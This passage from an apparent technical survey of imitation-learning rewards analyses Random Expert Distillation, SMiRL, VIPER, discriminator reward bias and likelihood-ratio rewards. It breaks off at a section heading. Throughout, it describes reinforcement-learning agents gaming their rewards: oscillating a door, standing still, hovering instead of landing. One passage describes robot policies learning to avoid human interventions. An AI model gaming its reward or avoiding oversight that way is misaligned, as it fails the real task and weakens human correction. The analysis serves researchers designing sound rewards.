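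The expert can also break the condition. If it once let the door swing back from 38 to 40 degrees before closing it, an agent can earn the full reward by swinging the door between those two angles. Leaving information out of the state has a similar effect, because two situations that required different moves then look like one state with two successors.

### Random Expert Distillation

The set of state-action pairs that the expert ever visits is called its support. With continuous states, the designer has to estimate the support from a finite recording and needs a score that rises gradually as the agent gets closer to it. *Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) proposed a simple way to get such a score, two years before Ciosek supplied the theory for the finite case.

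The method, RED for short, uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, so it turns each state-action pair into an arbitrary list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce these numbers, but only on the expert's pairs. After training, the two networks nearly agree on pairs like the expert's and usually disagree elsewhere, where the second network has had no practice. If $L(s,a)$ is the squared difference between their outputs, the reward is

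$$r(s,a) = \exp(-\sigma L(s,a)),$$

with $\sigma$ chosen so that the expert's own pairs score close to 1. The networks then stay fixed while the agent learns.

The difference between the two networks' outputs reflects only how close a pair is to the training data. The random numbers carry no information about the task, and neither network forecasts anything. Researchers introduced the same method in 2018 as an exploration bonus, where a large difference marks a situation as new and earns the agent more reward. RED instead gives the agent more reward when the difference is small.

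This can go wrong in two ways. The networks may happen to give matching outputs on a pair far from the expert's, which would give an unfamiliar situation a high reward. Averaging over several random networks makes this less likely. The second network could also learn to copy the first everywhere, and then every situation would look familiar. Wang and colleagues did not see this with ordinary training, but they note that the method lacks the guarantees of the kernel methods that inspired it.

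The table compares the true returns of RED and GAIL on five simulated control tasks, with four expert trajectories per task. GAIL trains a discriminator on state-action pairs.

| Task | GAIL | RED | RED's starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,614 ± 7 | 3,626 ± 4 | random |
| HalfCheetah | 4,516 ± 549 | 3,072 ± 85 | cloned from the expert |
| Reacher | −32.4 ± 39.8 | −10.4 ± 5.2 | random |
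| Walker2d | 4,878 ± 2,848 | 4,481 ± 21 | random |
| Ant | 3,187 ± 904 | 3,553 ± 349 | cloned from the expert |

RED performs about as well as GAIL overall and is much steadier, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its fixed reward. But on HalfCheetah and Ant, RED had to start from a policy already trained by behaviour cloning, whereas GAIL could start from a random one. They suggest that GAIL's changing reward gives the agent more reason to explore. A fixed support reward is close to zero everywhere far from the expert, so it may do little to guide an agent that starts there.

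In another experiment, a human drove a simulated car once along a straight track with obstacles. The learned policies all began as clones of this driver. A full run without a collision scored 7,485. RED averaged 4,825 and completed the track in its best run, while behaviour cloning averaged 1,033 and GAIL 795. RED's reward dropped almost to zero when the car crashed, nearly crashed or left the road, because the driver had never been in those situations. On this task, unfamiliar situations were also bad ones. Wang and colleagues relied on this when they added a penalty for ending an episode far from the expert's support. They list the penalty only for RED and a close variant, so it may explain part of RED's lead.

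### Successors from 2025

Chaudhary and Behera (2025), in *From Novelty to Imitation*, applied the two-network idea to state changes, which removes the need for the expert's actions. Their offline method, ReLOAD, scores the state changes in an existing dataset of mixed quality. A standard algorithm then learns a policy from the scored data without further trial and error.

The ReLOAD experiments used D4RL, a collection of recorded data on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. With one expert trajectory, ReLOAD averaged 81.5 over nine locomotion datasets, compared with 76.9 for the same learning algorithm given the true reward. On six maze datasets, it scored 70.8 against 65.2. On eight datasets of a robot hand, it averaged 20.7 against 14.8, but nearly all of that score came from a pen-turning task. Both methods did little better than a random policy on the door, hammer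 and relocation tasks, so the paper's description of ReLOAD as reliable on the noisier of these datasets seems generous.

The ReLOAD experiments also used the true reward, because Chaudhary and Behera picked the trajectory with the highest true return in each dataset as the expert. The method needs no reward for individual steps, but someone or something still has to identify a successful trajectory.

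They also offer a theorem meant to show that the average difference between the two networks is larger on the mixed dataset than on the expert's data. They assume that the difference is larger on some part of the data outside the expert's support, and conclude that it is larger on average over all the data outside it, which doesn't follow. Suppose the average difference is 0.10 on the expert's data, and that outside the support it is 0.12 on one half and 0 on the other. The assumption holds, but the average outside is 0.06. Even a correct result about averages would still allow many bad state changes to score higher than good ones.

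*SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded reward instead of only checking whether the expert visited a state-action pair. For each pair, it learns a vector that sums the features of the situations the expert goes on to visit, giving later ones less weight. The reward is the vector's length, which Azad and colleagues interpret as a measure of how often the expert visits the pair.

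A simple case suggests a slightly different interpretation. Suppose every state has its own feature and actions are ignored. With a discount factor of 0.9, the vector has length 10 if the expert stays where it is forever, and about 2.3 if it always moves to a new state. If the expert takes 10 steps to reach a state and then stays there, the length is 4.1. The reward is therefore high where the expert's future is concentrated in a few states. It usefully rises towards the goal if the expert stops there, but also towards anywhere else the expert waited for a long time.

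Azad and colleagues found that agents trained on SR-Reward did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. With one of their two algorithms, for example, agents trained on SR-Reward scored 110 on Hopper, 74 on Walker2d and 117 on hammering a nail, while agents trained on the true reward scored 110, 84 and 71. Behaviour cloning scored 109, 71 and 114 on these tasks, so the expert data may have been good enough for almost any method that stays close to it to work. SR-Reward had a clearer advantage over cloning on two harder manipulation tasks, scoring 71 against 51 on stacking cubes and 52 against 20 on turning a tap.

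These scores come from the best checkpoint of each training run, which Azad and colleagues chose by measuring the true return every 10,000 steps. They did this for every method, so the comparison is fair. But the scores don't show whether an agent would have got worse at the task if it had kept maximising the resemblance reward.

They also warn that their network can give inflated rewards far from the demonstrations. To counter this, they add noise to the expert's pairs and train the network to give the altered pairs less reward. This works only near the demonstrations. An agent that explores freely could still find a distant state to which the network mistakenly gives a high reward, so they confined their experiments to fixed datasets.

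The third successor does let the agent explore. Li, Huang and Su (2025), in *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning*, train one network on the expert's state-action pairs and another on the agent's own. Both learn to match the same group of random networks. In the version they tested, the reward is proportional to

$$0.2\,b_A - 0.8\,b_E,$$

where $b_E$ measures how unfamiliar a pair is compared with the expert's data and $b_A$ how unfamiliar it is compared with the agent's. The second term draws the agent towards the expert, and the first is an exploration bonus that makes places the agent has often visited less attractive. This is a step towards the likelihood-ratio rewards of a later section.

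With 100 expert trajectories per task, agents trained this way succeeded in 81 to 99 per cent of attempts on six Meta-World tasks, averaging 93 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for behaviour cloning. On three ManiSkill2 tasks they succeeded in 84 to 93 per cent. VIPER's reward had made agents less successful on tasks from the same two families, but the comparison is loose because VIPER had to work from images, without expert actions. Li, Huang and Su's method also depends on its inputs. It computes familiarity in a compressed representation that the agent learns along with the environment's dynamics. With raw observations instead, results were slightly worse on simple bodies, and training failed entirely on complex ones.

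### Familiarity without an expert

If familiarity leads to success because the expert was successful, it should lose its value when there is no expert. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, show that this isn't always so. Their agent starts each episode with no demonstrations. At every step it fits a simple probability model to the states it has seen so far in the episode, and its reward is the log-likelihood of the new state under that model:

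$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

The agent therefore receives more reward for situations like those it has already been in. Because the agent's behaviour changes the model, the policy also receives the model's current parameters. The agent can then learn to accept some surprising states early on to reach a place where later states are predictable. Maximising the total reward amounts to keeping the entropy of the visited states low.

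Rewarding familiar situations produced nearly perfect play in Tetris. After 3,000 rounds of training the agent had no losses, and it played about as well as an agent rewarded for not losing. Pieces keep falling and the board fills up unless the player clears rows, so a nearly empty board is both the most predictable outcome and the one a player wants. Agents also learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Two standard exploration bonuses, which reward novelty, worked badly because they led agents to pile up ever more varied blocks in Tetris and to throw the humanoid off the cliff.

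Berseth and colleagues call such environments unstable, meaning that surprising things happen unless the agent prevents them. They measured instability by comparing how spread out the visited states are under random, novelty-seeking and surprise-minimising behaviour. Tetris, the Doom games and a few Atari games such as Space Invaders were unstable by this measure, but most Atari games were not. They write that their method may keep entropy low in a trivial way in a static environment, and they expect it to do poorly on most Atari games.

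The same method can use demonstrations if the designer puts expert states into the model at the start of the episode. Adding eight walking trajectories to surprise minimisation and the walking reward helped a humanoid learn faster and fall less often, though the demonstrations were not the only source of its success.

In Flappy Bird and the driving experiment, failure is a sudden change to an unusual situation, so an agent might avoid it by keeping its surroundings predictable, even if it has learned nothing specific from the expert. Strong scores on survival tasks like these are therefore weaker evidence for resemblance rewards than strong scores on tasks such as stacking cubes, where doing nothing is safe.

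### The dark-room problem

Philosophers and neuroscientists have debated a similar issue about living things. The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that organisms act to keep their surprise low. Critics object that an organism could best do that by finding a dark, quiet room and never leaving. According to *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith recently restated this objection, arguing that the dark room's limited appeal shows that perception and action must serve purposes besides reducing surprise.

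Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark reply that the objection is based on a misunderstanding of surprise. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, the argument is that surprise is always relative to a model, and an organism's model includes expectations from evolution and experience. An animal that expects to be fed and watered would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that whether a dark room is surprising depends on the species, since a bat might well expect to spend its time in the dark.

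The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it relies mostly on the model. Minimising surprise leads to good behaviour if the model already treats bad situations as unlikely. An agent that fits its model to its own recent past can't rely on this. Suppose it estimates the probability of darkness as $(n+1)/(n+2)$ after $n$ dark steps. After 98 steps the probability is 99 per cent, and the surprise of another dark step is only 0.01 nats. Under a fixed model that gives darkness a probability of 0.1 per cent, the surprise would be 6.9 nats at every step, however long the agent stayed.

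Expert recordings can supply such a fixed model. Like evolution in the reply, they make the situations of a successful agent the expected ones. But this protection is weaker when the model predicts the next state from earlier ones. Even if no recording shows a dark room, such a model may correctly predict that an eleventh dark frame will follow the first ten.

### When familiarity and success coincide

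In a task that the agent has to finish, such as closing a door, the agent can collect the full reward forever and still fail if a series of familiar state changes leads back to where it started without passing through success. Standing still is the shortest such loop, and swinging the door back and forth between 38 and 40 degrees is another.

If there is no such loop, an agent that makes only familiar changes can't revisit a state before it succeeds. With $n$ familiar states, it must therefore succeed within $n$ steps. This condition is weaker than requiring each state to have a single familiar successor, because experts can take different routes as long as those routes don't combine into a loop.

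In practice, the agent will make some unfamiliar changes. If these are a share $\kappa$ of its steps and episodes last $T$ steps, the average number per episode is $\kappa T$, so at least a share $1-\kappa T$ of episodes contain none. With no loops and enough time, this share is also a lower limit on the success rate. For episodes of 100 steps and one unfamiliar change in every 1,000 steps, the limit is 90 per cent. A graded reward weakens this argument, since an agent that moves the door back and forth by a tenth of a degree may make no strictly familiar changes and still score nearly as high as one that closes it.

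In tasks where success means avoiding failure, such as staying upright or keeping a Tetris board clear, loops do no harm. A running gait is itself a loop. Rewarding familiarity is enough for these tasks if no familiar state change is a failure. This condition holds if the experts never failed in the recordings and the features being compared distinguish failures from other state changes. Rewarding familiarity therefore works more easily in locomotion and survival games than in manipulation.

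In both cases, the agent must also be able to find the familiar region, and the score must be low everywhere else. RED needed a cloned policy to reach that region on HalfCheetah and Ant, and Li, Huang and Su added an exploration bonus. If finishing the task ends the episode, the agent must not lose reward by finishing. Otherwise, even without a loop of familiar states, the agent may earn more reward by reopening the door just before it latches, taking a few unfamiliar steps, and repeating the familiar ones.

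## Why standing still or lingering can score highest

Some resemblance rewards give an agent more reward for standing still than for doing the task. This can happen even with ordinary recordings. People and robots move slowly relative to the frame rates of cameras and simulators, so most pairs of consecutive frames are nearly identical, and a model trained on these pairs learns to predict almost no change.

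### A corridor five cells long

Suppose an expert walks down a corridor to a goal five cells away. At each step it stays put with probability 0.8 and advances one cell with probability 0.2, so it takes 25 steps on average. The predictor learns these probabilities exactly from unlimited recordings, so nothing below results from a badly trained model.

A predictor trained on squared error forecasts the average move, an advance of 0.2 cells. The agent can only stay or advance one cell, so it misses the forecast by 0.2 if it stays and by 0.8 if it advances. Staying therefore earns more at every cell before the goal. Staying also earns more under a log-likelihood reward, where it scores log 0.8 = −0.223 and advancing scores log 0.2 = −1.609.

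The agent may still have a reason to walk if the goal makes up for the cost of getting there. Suppose the recordings continue after the expert arrives and show it resting at the goal. The goal cell is then perfectly predictable, and every step there scores 0. Without discounting, the returns for an episode of $T$ steps are

$$\text{standing still: } -0.223\,T \qquad\qquad \text{walking: } 5\times(-1.609) = -8.05.$$

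Standing still and walking to the goal score the same at an episode length of about 36.1 steps, so walking scores higher only in episodes of 37 steps or more. In a 30-step episode, which is longer than the expert usually needs, the agent scores −6.7 by standing at the start and −8.05 by reaching the goal.

The break-even point depends on the shape of the reward. If the penalty is the plain distance, walking incurs 4 in total and standing still incurs 0.2 per step, so walking scores higher in episodes of at least 21 steps. If the penalty is the squared distance, the figures are 3.2 and 0.04, and walking scores higher only from 81 steps. In an endless episode with the log-likelihood reward, the agent walks from the start only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.971. At γ = 0.95, it finishes the walk if it begins one or two cells from the goal and stands still if it begins further away.

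Many recordings stop as soon as the expert finishes the task, so they don't show the expert resting at the goal. If the model treats the goal like any other cell, staying there also scores −0.223 per step, and the agent never recovers the 6.9 points it lost by walking. Standing at the start then scores higher in episodes of any length. Whether the agent learns the task can therefore depend on whether the recordings continue after the expert reaches the goal.

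An agent can also get stuck partway. Suppose the corridor has a bench five cells before the goal, and an expert who has sat down stays seated with probability 0.99 at each step. A seated agent loses only 0.01 in reward per step by staying there, but 12.7 in total by getting up and walking to the goal. Getting up therefore gives a higher total reward only if more than about 1,260 steps remain in the episode.

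The expert itself would score badly. On its way to the goal it collects −12.5 on average, whereas an agent that stood still for the same 25 steps would collect −5.6. (Adding a reward for entropy changes this comparison.)

Unlike this predictor, real ones can often use earlier frames. If the expert always paused for exactly four steps and then advanced, a predictor with a long enough memory would predict the advance and assign a low probability to a longer pause. Memory doesn't help when the expert pauses at random, as it does here.

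### Comparing frames further apart

Now suppose the predictor compares frames $n$ steps apart, so the expert has $n$ chances to advance between them. Far enough from the goal, the probability of no advance is $0.8^n$ and the probability of exactly one advance is $n \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{n-1}$.

| Steps between frames | No advance | One advance | Two advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | – |
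| 3 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

At a gap of five steps, one advance is more likely than none. If the agent is scored once every five steps and advances one cell each time, it reaches the goal after 25 steps with a total of about −4.0, whereas standing still for 25 steps scores −5.6. Advancing now scores higher even before the agent reaches the goal. With a squared-error predictor, this already happens at a gap of three steps, because the predictor forecasts an advance of 0.6 cells, which is closer to one cell than to none.

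The right gap depends on the expert's speed. For an expert that advances with probability 0.05 at each step, the gap has to be at least 20 steps. If the expert moves quickly in some parts of a task and slowly in others, there may be no single suitable gap. Scoring only every twentieth frame would also leave the agent free to do almost anything in between.

### VIPER's stationary policies

VIPER had this problem on RLBench's simulated robot-arm tasks. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) reports that the video model for these tasks at first gave high likelihoods to stationary trajectories, and agents trained on it rarely moved or touched anything. The paper suggests two possible causes, the simulator's high command rate and the arm's slow acceleration at the start of each demonstration, which both leave very little movement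 between neighbouring frames.

They fixed it by training the model on only every fourth frame and comparing each of the agent's frames with those four, eight and twelve steps earlier. The model took four frames at a time, so its window grew from 3 steps to 12. VIPER then did better on RLBench than an agent trained on the tasks' own rewards, which arrive only after long sequences of actions. Escontrela and colleagues don't test their two explanations separately, but the success of such a simple change suggests that the model had learned enough about the task and that the time scale was the problem.

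Escontrela and colleagues also replaced the video model with a network called BYOL, which makes a single forecast in a learned representation and scores the agent by its distance from that forecast. Agents trained this way on Control Suite tasks often ended up in a stationary pose that earned high reward. They say the network couldn't forecast accurately more than a few steps ahead and couldn't represent several possible futures. The squared-error predictor in the corridor is similar, because its single forecast falls between moving and staying but closer to staying.

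If the model doesn't condition on earlier frames, the reward is just the log-likelihood of the current frame. Escontrela and colleagues expect this to produce stationary behaviour on many tasks, but standing still isn't always a failure. Suppose the corridor recordings last 100 frames, of which the expert spends 75 at the goal and 5 in each of the other cells. An agent scored on single frames gets −0.29 per step at the goal and −3.0 elsewhere, so it walks to the goal and stays there. In a running task, however, the likeliest frame is one moment of a stride, and the agent can only keep collecting the reward for that frame by holding the pose.

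Giving VIPER's model more past frames improved results on the Control Suite tasks, with diminishing returns. But Escontrela and colleagues warn that if the environment or the demonstrator is noisy, the agent may prefer states where the model is least uncertain. The bench in the corridor is one such state.

### Mario at the starting line

Kimura and colleagues met a slightly different version of the problem in Super Mario Bros., the last of their 2018 experiments. They collected 15 videos of the game's first stage from five expert players, about 25,000 frames in all. The plain reward was

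$$r_t = 1 - d,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the predicted frame and the real one. Mario learned to stay at the start, where enemies don't appear unless he moves, and collected positive reward at every step.

They replaced the plain reward with $r_t = \max(0,\ \zeta - d)$ and set the threshold ζ to 0.025, based on the reward for standing at the start. If that was roughly Mario's error while standing there, the plain reward had given him about 0.975 per step out of a possible 1. Running could therefore add at most about 0.025 per step, and it exposed him to enemies that could end the episode. Because standing still was much safer, it could score higher over a whole episode even if running matched the videos slightly better.

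This may be why Mario still stood at the start even though Kimura and colleagues had skipped 36 frames at a time when preparing the videos. They skipped frames because people can't play as fast as the agent.

With the threshold, standing at the start earns about nothing, and only better-predicted moves are rewarded. Agents trained on this reward learned to travel through the stage faster than agents rewarded for curiosity or for changes in the game score. They also reached a good policy sooner than agents rewarded for changes in Mario's position, the hand-written measure of progress. The stage was hard enough that even agents with the position reward didn't always reach the end.

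The fix requires knowing which behaviour to rule out and measuring how much reward it earns. It also removes a reason to stand still without necessarily giving the agent a reason to move. In the corridor, a threshold of 0.2 on the distance from the squared-error predictor's prediction would reduce the reward for staying to 0, but advancing would also earn 0 because it misses the prediction by 0.8.

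### Rewards that pay for longer or shorter episodes

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if episodes have a fixed length. When the agent can end an episode early, the total added depends on how long the episode lasts, so the constant can change which behaviour scores highest.

Suppose reaching the goal in the corridor ends the episode. The log-likelihood reward is negative before the goal and zero afterwards, so, as before, walking to the goal scores higher than standing still over 37 steps or more. If we now add 2 to every reward, staying earns 1.78 per step and advancing earns 0.39, so walking to the goal earns 1.95 in total. An agent that stands still earns more than that in two steps and never has a reason to finish.

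Negative rewards create the opposite problem if there is more than one way to end an episode. Suppose there is a pit beside the start, and the model gives falling into it a probability of 0.1 per cent. Falling in scores −6.9 and ends the episode. That is a higher score than walking to the goal (−8.05) or standing still for 31 steps or more.

The sign of a likelihood reward can depend on the units of measurement. Measuring a position in millimetres instead of metres divides its probability density by 1,000, which lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 per coordinate at every step. With the same expert and task, a reward of 3 per step for a single coordinate becomes −3.9, so the reward favors short episodes instead of long ones.

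Shifting every reward so that the expert averages zero doesn't solve the problem. In the corridor, the expert averages −0.50 per step before the goal, so the shift adds 0.50 to every reward. Staying is more likely than the expert's average move, so it is now worth +0.28, while advancing is worth −1.11. If the goal ends the episode, an agent can keep earning reward by standing still.

### Discriminator-Actor-Critic and reward bias

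Research on this problem mostly concerns methods with a discriminator, which assigns a probability $c$ to "expert". Common rewards are $-\log(1-c)$, which is never negative, and $\log c$, which is never positive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that each builds in an assumption about the task. The usual algorithms treat everything after the end of an episode as worth zero, so the positive reward acts as a bonus for surviving and the negative one as a penalty for taking time.

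Their example has three states, A, B and the goal. The expert goes from A to B to the goal, so each move makes up half its steps. Another policy goes back once, taking the route A, B, A, B, goal. Half its steps are from A to B, a quarter are from B back to A, and a quarter are from B to the goal. Given these shares, an ideal discriminator gives $c = 1/2$ for moving from A to B, $c = 2/3$ for reaching the goal and $c = 0$ for going back. With natural logarithms, the positive rewards for these moves are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the detour, so the agent gets more reward by taking the detour than by imitating the expert.

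Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, worked out how strong the temptation can be. Suppose the agent gets 1 for each expert action and 0 for any other, and is one step from finishing. Finishing earns 1. Alternating forever between a wrong action and a right one earns

$$0 + \gamma + 0 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2},$$

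which is more than 1 if γ is above 0.618. At γ = 0.99 it is about 50.

They tested several rewards in five small grid worlds, with 1,000 expert episodes for each task. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode before the time limit. In the other three, the agent can also end the episode by failing, for example by opening the wrong door or touching lava. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

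| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, $-\log(1-c)$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, $\log c$ | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Constant negative | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned value for endings | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Either sign, $\log c-\log(1-c)$ | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

With the positive reward, agents used up the whole time limit in every task. The constant negative reward contains no information about the expert, yet agents trained on it solve Empty completely, because they can only stop losing points by reaching the goal. In GoToDoor they succeed 38 per cent of the time, not far above the 25 per cent expected from opening the nearest of four doors. Each entry comes from only three training runs, but the collapse under positive rewards is too consistent to be chance.

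The reward that can be positive or negative did best. It penalises the agent for each wrong action, so the agent no longer gains by going back and forth. However, Kostrikov and colleagues note that this reward is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes the untrained agent from the expert, and the agent may then learn to end episodes quickly. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns similarly about heavy penalties in tasks with several possible endings.

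Implementation details can determine which bias an algorithm has. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tiny tasks in which the agent can leave early. The tasks differ only in whether each step is worth +1 or −1. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert when steps were worth +1 and did worse than random behaviour when they were worth −1. A third implementation showed the opposite pattern.

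### Giving the end of an episode a value

Kostrikov and colleagues treat the end of an episode as a state that the agent enters and never leaves. They add this state to both the expert's and the agent's trajectories and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. If that reward is $r_a$, ending an episode adds $\gamma r_a/(1-\gamma)$ to the return, or 99 times $r_a$ at γ = 0.99. The agent then has a reason to finish or keep going, whichever the expert did.

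They tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach a block or push it next to another. With 600 human demonstrations, the positive reward failed completely when endings were assigned a value of zero. When that value was learned instead, the agent quickly learned both tasks.

With this repair, every ending leads to the same added state, so the agent may collect the reward for finishing even after a failure. Jena and colleagues blame this for the poor results in the fifth row of the table, such as 26 per cent in GoToDoor. They used their own version of the algorithm, which may have learned more slowly than the original. An expert-only predictor would need a similar addition, and the final state would need enough information to distinguish a latched door from a broken one.

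In the game Lunar Lander, agents' scores depended heavily on what ended an episode. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2020) trained agents on ten human demonstrations of landing a spacecraft between two flags. Normally, an episode ends when the spacecraft lands, crashes or flies out of view. Under those rules, two versions of GAIL with non-negative rewards scored 258 and 251, about the same as the human expert's 254. When only a successful landing ended the episode, they scored −7 and 4. Landing was then the only way to stop the reward, and the agents mostly failed to land. When nothing ended the episode before the time limit, one version scored 170 and the other −69, and some agents hovered over the landing site.

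Learning a value for the ending raised the scores in the landing-only game to 110 and 186. Wang and colleagues did better by multiplying GAIL's reward by the fixed familiarity score from Random Expert Distillation, which gave 261 and 252. The states the expert visits include resting on the ground with the engines off, but not most hovering. The combined reward is still never negative, though, and agents kept switching between landing and partly hovering during training. The familiarity score alone gave only 14 in the normal game and −39 when nothing ended the episode early.

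Later papers disagree about how much harm a zero value does. *SQIL* (2019) found its method worked with endings worth zero, both in tasks where ending is bad and in tasks where success ends the episode. *LS-IQ* (2023) found that the zero value often kept a related method, IQ-Learn, from reaching the goal, and instead calculated the ending's value directly from the formula above. Kostrikov and colleagues had tried such a calculation and found it much less stable than learning the value. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) proposes underestimating the value of every ending, because it argues that avoiding failure matters more and that an agent that keeps exploring after a success may find a better one. That seems risky if the designer wants the agent to finish.

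The problem also appears in human oversight of robots. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes policies that keep learning while an expert can stop them. Even when the added reward for interventions was zero, ending the episode at each stop taught the policy to put avoiding stops above everything else, and its success rate collapsed. The remedy was to treat each stop as a break in the recording. The algorithm still estimates the return the agent could have earned from the next state, so the agent doesn't lose that return when the expert stops it.

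### Endings that reveal the task

If an episode ends when the agent fails, the ending gives the agent information about the task. A positive reward at each step is then enough to teach it to avoid failure, whatever the expert did. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, note that a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough for a high score in the Atari game Breakout. Kostrikov and colleagues found something similar in Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. They replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5. The agent scored about 1,000 without any demonstrations, which was roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behaviour cloning achieved.

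The same happens with negative rewards when success ends the episode. In *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* (Dsouza, 2022), a discriminator trained without the expert's data gave everything the same negative reward. Agents trained on this reward solved several mazes from images, while agents trained with the expert's videos failed. The constant reward stopped working when lava could also end the episode. Several rewards fixed at a constant from the beginning didn't work, so the effect isn't entirely reliable.

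The documentation of imitation, a software library for imitation learning, says that in common test tasks such as balancing a pole, an algorithm only has to learn the sign of the reward. It recommends fixed-length episodes, and by default the library doesn't allow GAIL and similar methods to train on anything else. Giving episode endings a learned value lets algorithms with different biases use the information in those endings equally well, but doesn't remove it.

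Agents trained on a fixed dataset can also succeed for reasons unrelated to what the reward measures. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in dozens of datasets with zeros, random numbers or their negatives. Standard algorithms still learned good policies on many of them. These algorithms avoid actions that might lead outside the data, and in datasets where failures were cut short, the longest trajectories tend to be the successful ones. The datasets included D4RL, which was also used to test ReLOAD in 2025. Strong results there are hard to credit to a resemblance reward unless it is compared with a meaningless one.

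### What Flappy Bird shows

The predictor's reward in Flappy Bird was always positive, and a constant reward of 1 would also have encouraged the bird to stay in the air. Kimura and colleagues didn't test a constant reward, so their experiment can't show how much of the bird's skill came from the ten expert episodes and how much came from losing the reward after a crash.

The comparison with the hand-written reward doesn't show how much the predictor contributed. The hand-written reward was up to ten times smaller for each step alive, and that difference could itself have affected the speed of learning. Still, the predictor probably contributed something, since a constant reward gives no sign of a bad flap until the bird crashes.

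Training with a constant reward at the same average level would measure that contribution. Another test would be to restart the game after a crash without telling the learning algorithm that the game had ended, as Burda and colleagues did in their curiosity experiments. The bird would then learn nothing from a constant reward, so any skill it learned from the predictor's reward would have to come from the predictor.

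The same kind of always-positive reward kept the bird flying and Mario at the starting line. The bird had to play to survive because it would soon hit something if it did nothing, but Mario could survive by staying where he was.

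## Matching the expert's distribution instead of seeking its likeliest sequence

An agent that copies the corridor expert exactly, pauses included, earns less log-likelihood reward before the goal than one that never moves. Escontrela and colleagues illustrate this weakness with a weighted coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The likeliest sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but its probability is about 1 in $10^{222}$. The number of heads nearly always falls between 550 and 650.

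If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, any particular sequence of 600 heads and 400 tails is much less likely than 1,000 heads, with a log-likelihood of −673 compared with −511. But there are more than $10^{290}$ such sequences, so getting one of them is far more likely than getting all heads. An agent that could choose how each toss landed, and whose reward was the log-likelihood, would choose heads every time and outscore the real coin by about 162.

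Escontrela and colleagues mention a similar effect in models trained on images of handwritten digits. The likeliest image under such a model is often a blank background, although none of the training images is blank.

### The missing entropy

The alternative is for the agent to produce each sequence about as often as the expert does. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the expert produces the state sequence $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the agent does. The KL divergence from the agent to the expert is

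$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x) - \log p(x)] = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - H(q),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ is an average over the agent's own sequences and $H(q)$ is their entropy. Making the divergence small therefore means maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] + H(q).$$

A plain log-likelihood reward keeps only the first term, so the agent gains nothing from variety, and its best policy is to always produce the most likely sequence it can reach. With both terms, the highest possible total is zero, and the agent reaches it only when $q = p$.

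The table shows both terms per toss for an agent that makes the coin land heads with different probabilities.

| Probability of heads | Likelihood term | Entropy term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.714 | 0.693 | −0.020 |
| 0.6 | −0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.592 | 0.500 | −0.092 |
| 1 | −0.511 | 0 | −0.511 |

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the total splits into a reward for each step:

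$$r_t = \log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_1,\dots,s_t) - \log q(s_{t+1}\mid s_1,\dots,s_t).$$

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It is high when the agent does something the expert does more often than the agent currently does.

### The corridor with a likelihood ratio

In the corridor, an agent that stays with probability 0.8 and advances with probability 0.2 now scores zero, because the two logarithms cancel at every step. An agent that always stays scores log 0.8 − log 1 = −0.223 per step. The plain reward ranked them the other way, with the first agent averaging −0.50 per step before the goal and the second −0.223.

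Like the reward from an ideal discriminator, this one changes as the agent learns. Suppose the agent advances only 1 per cent of the time. Advancing earns log(0.2/0.01) = 3.00 and staying earns log(0.8/0.99) = −0.21, so the agent learns to advance more often. As it does, the reward for advancing falls, and both rewards are zero once the agent advances 20 per cent of the time.

The ratio also removes the agent's reason to avoid unpredictable places. Suppose a lamp in one stretch of the corridor flickers on and off at random. Under the plain reward, the agent loses an extra 0.69 at every step there, however well it behaves. Under the ratio, the expert's model and the agent's both give each state of the lamp a probability of one half, so the lamp has no effect on the reward. This holds only if both models have learned the flicker equally well.

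### FORM

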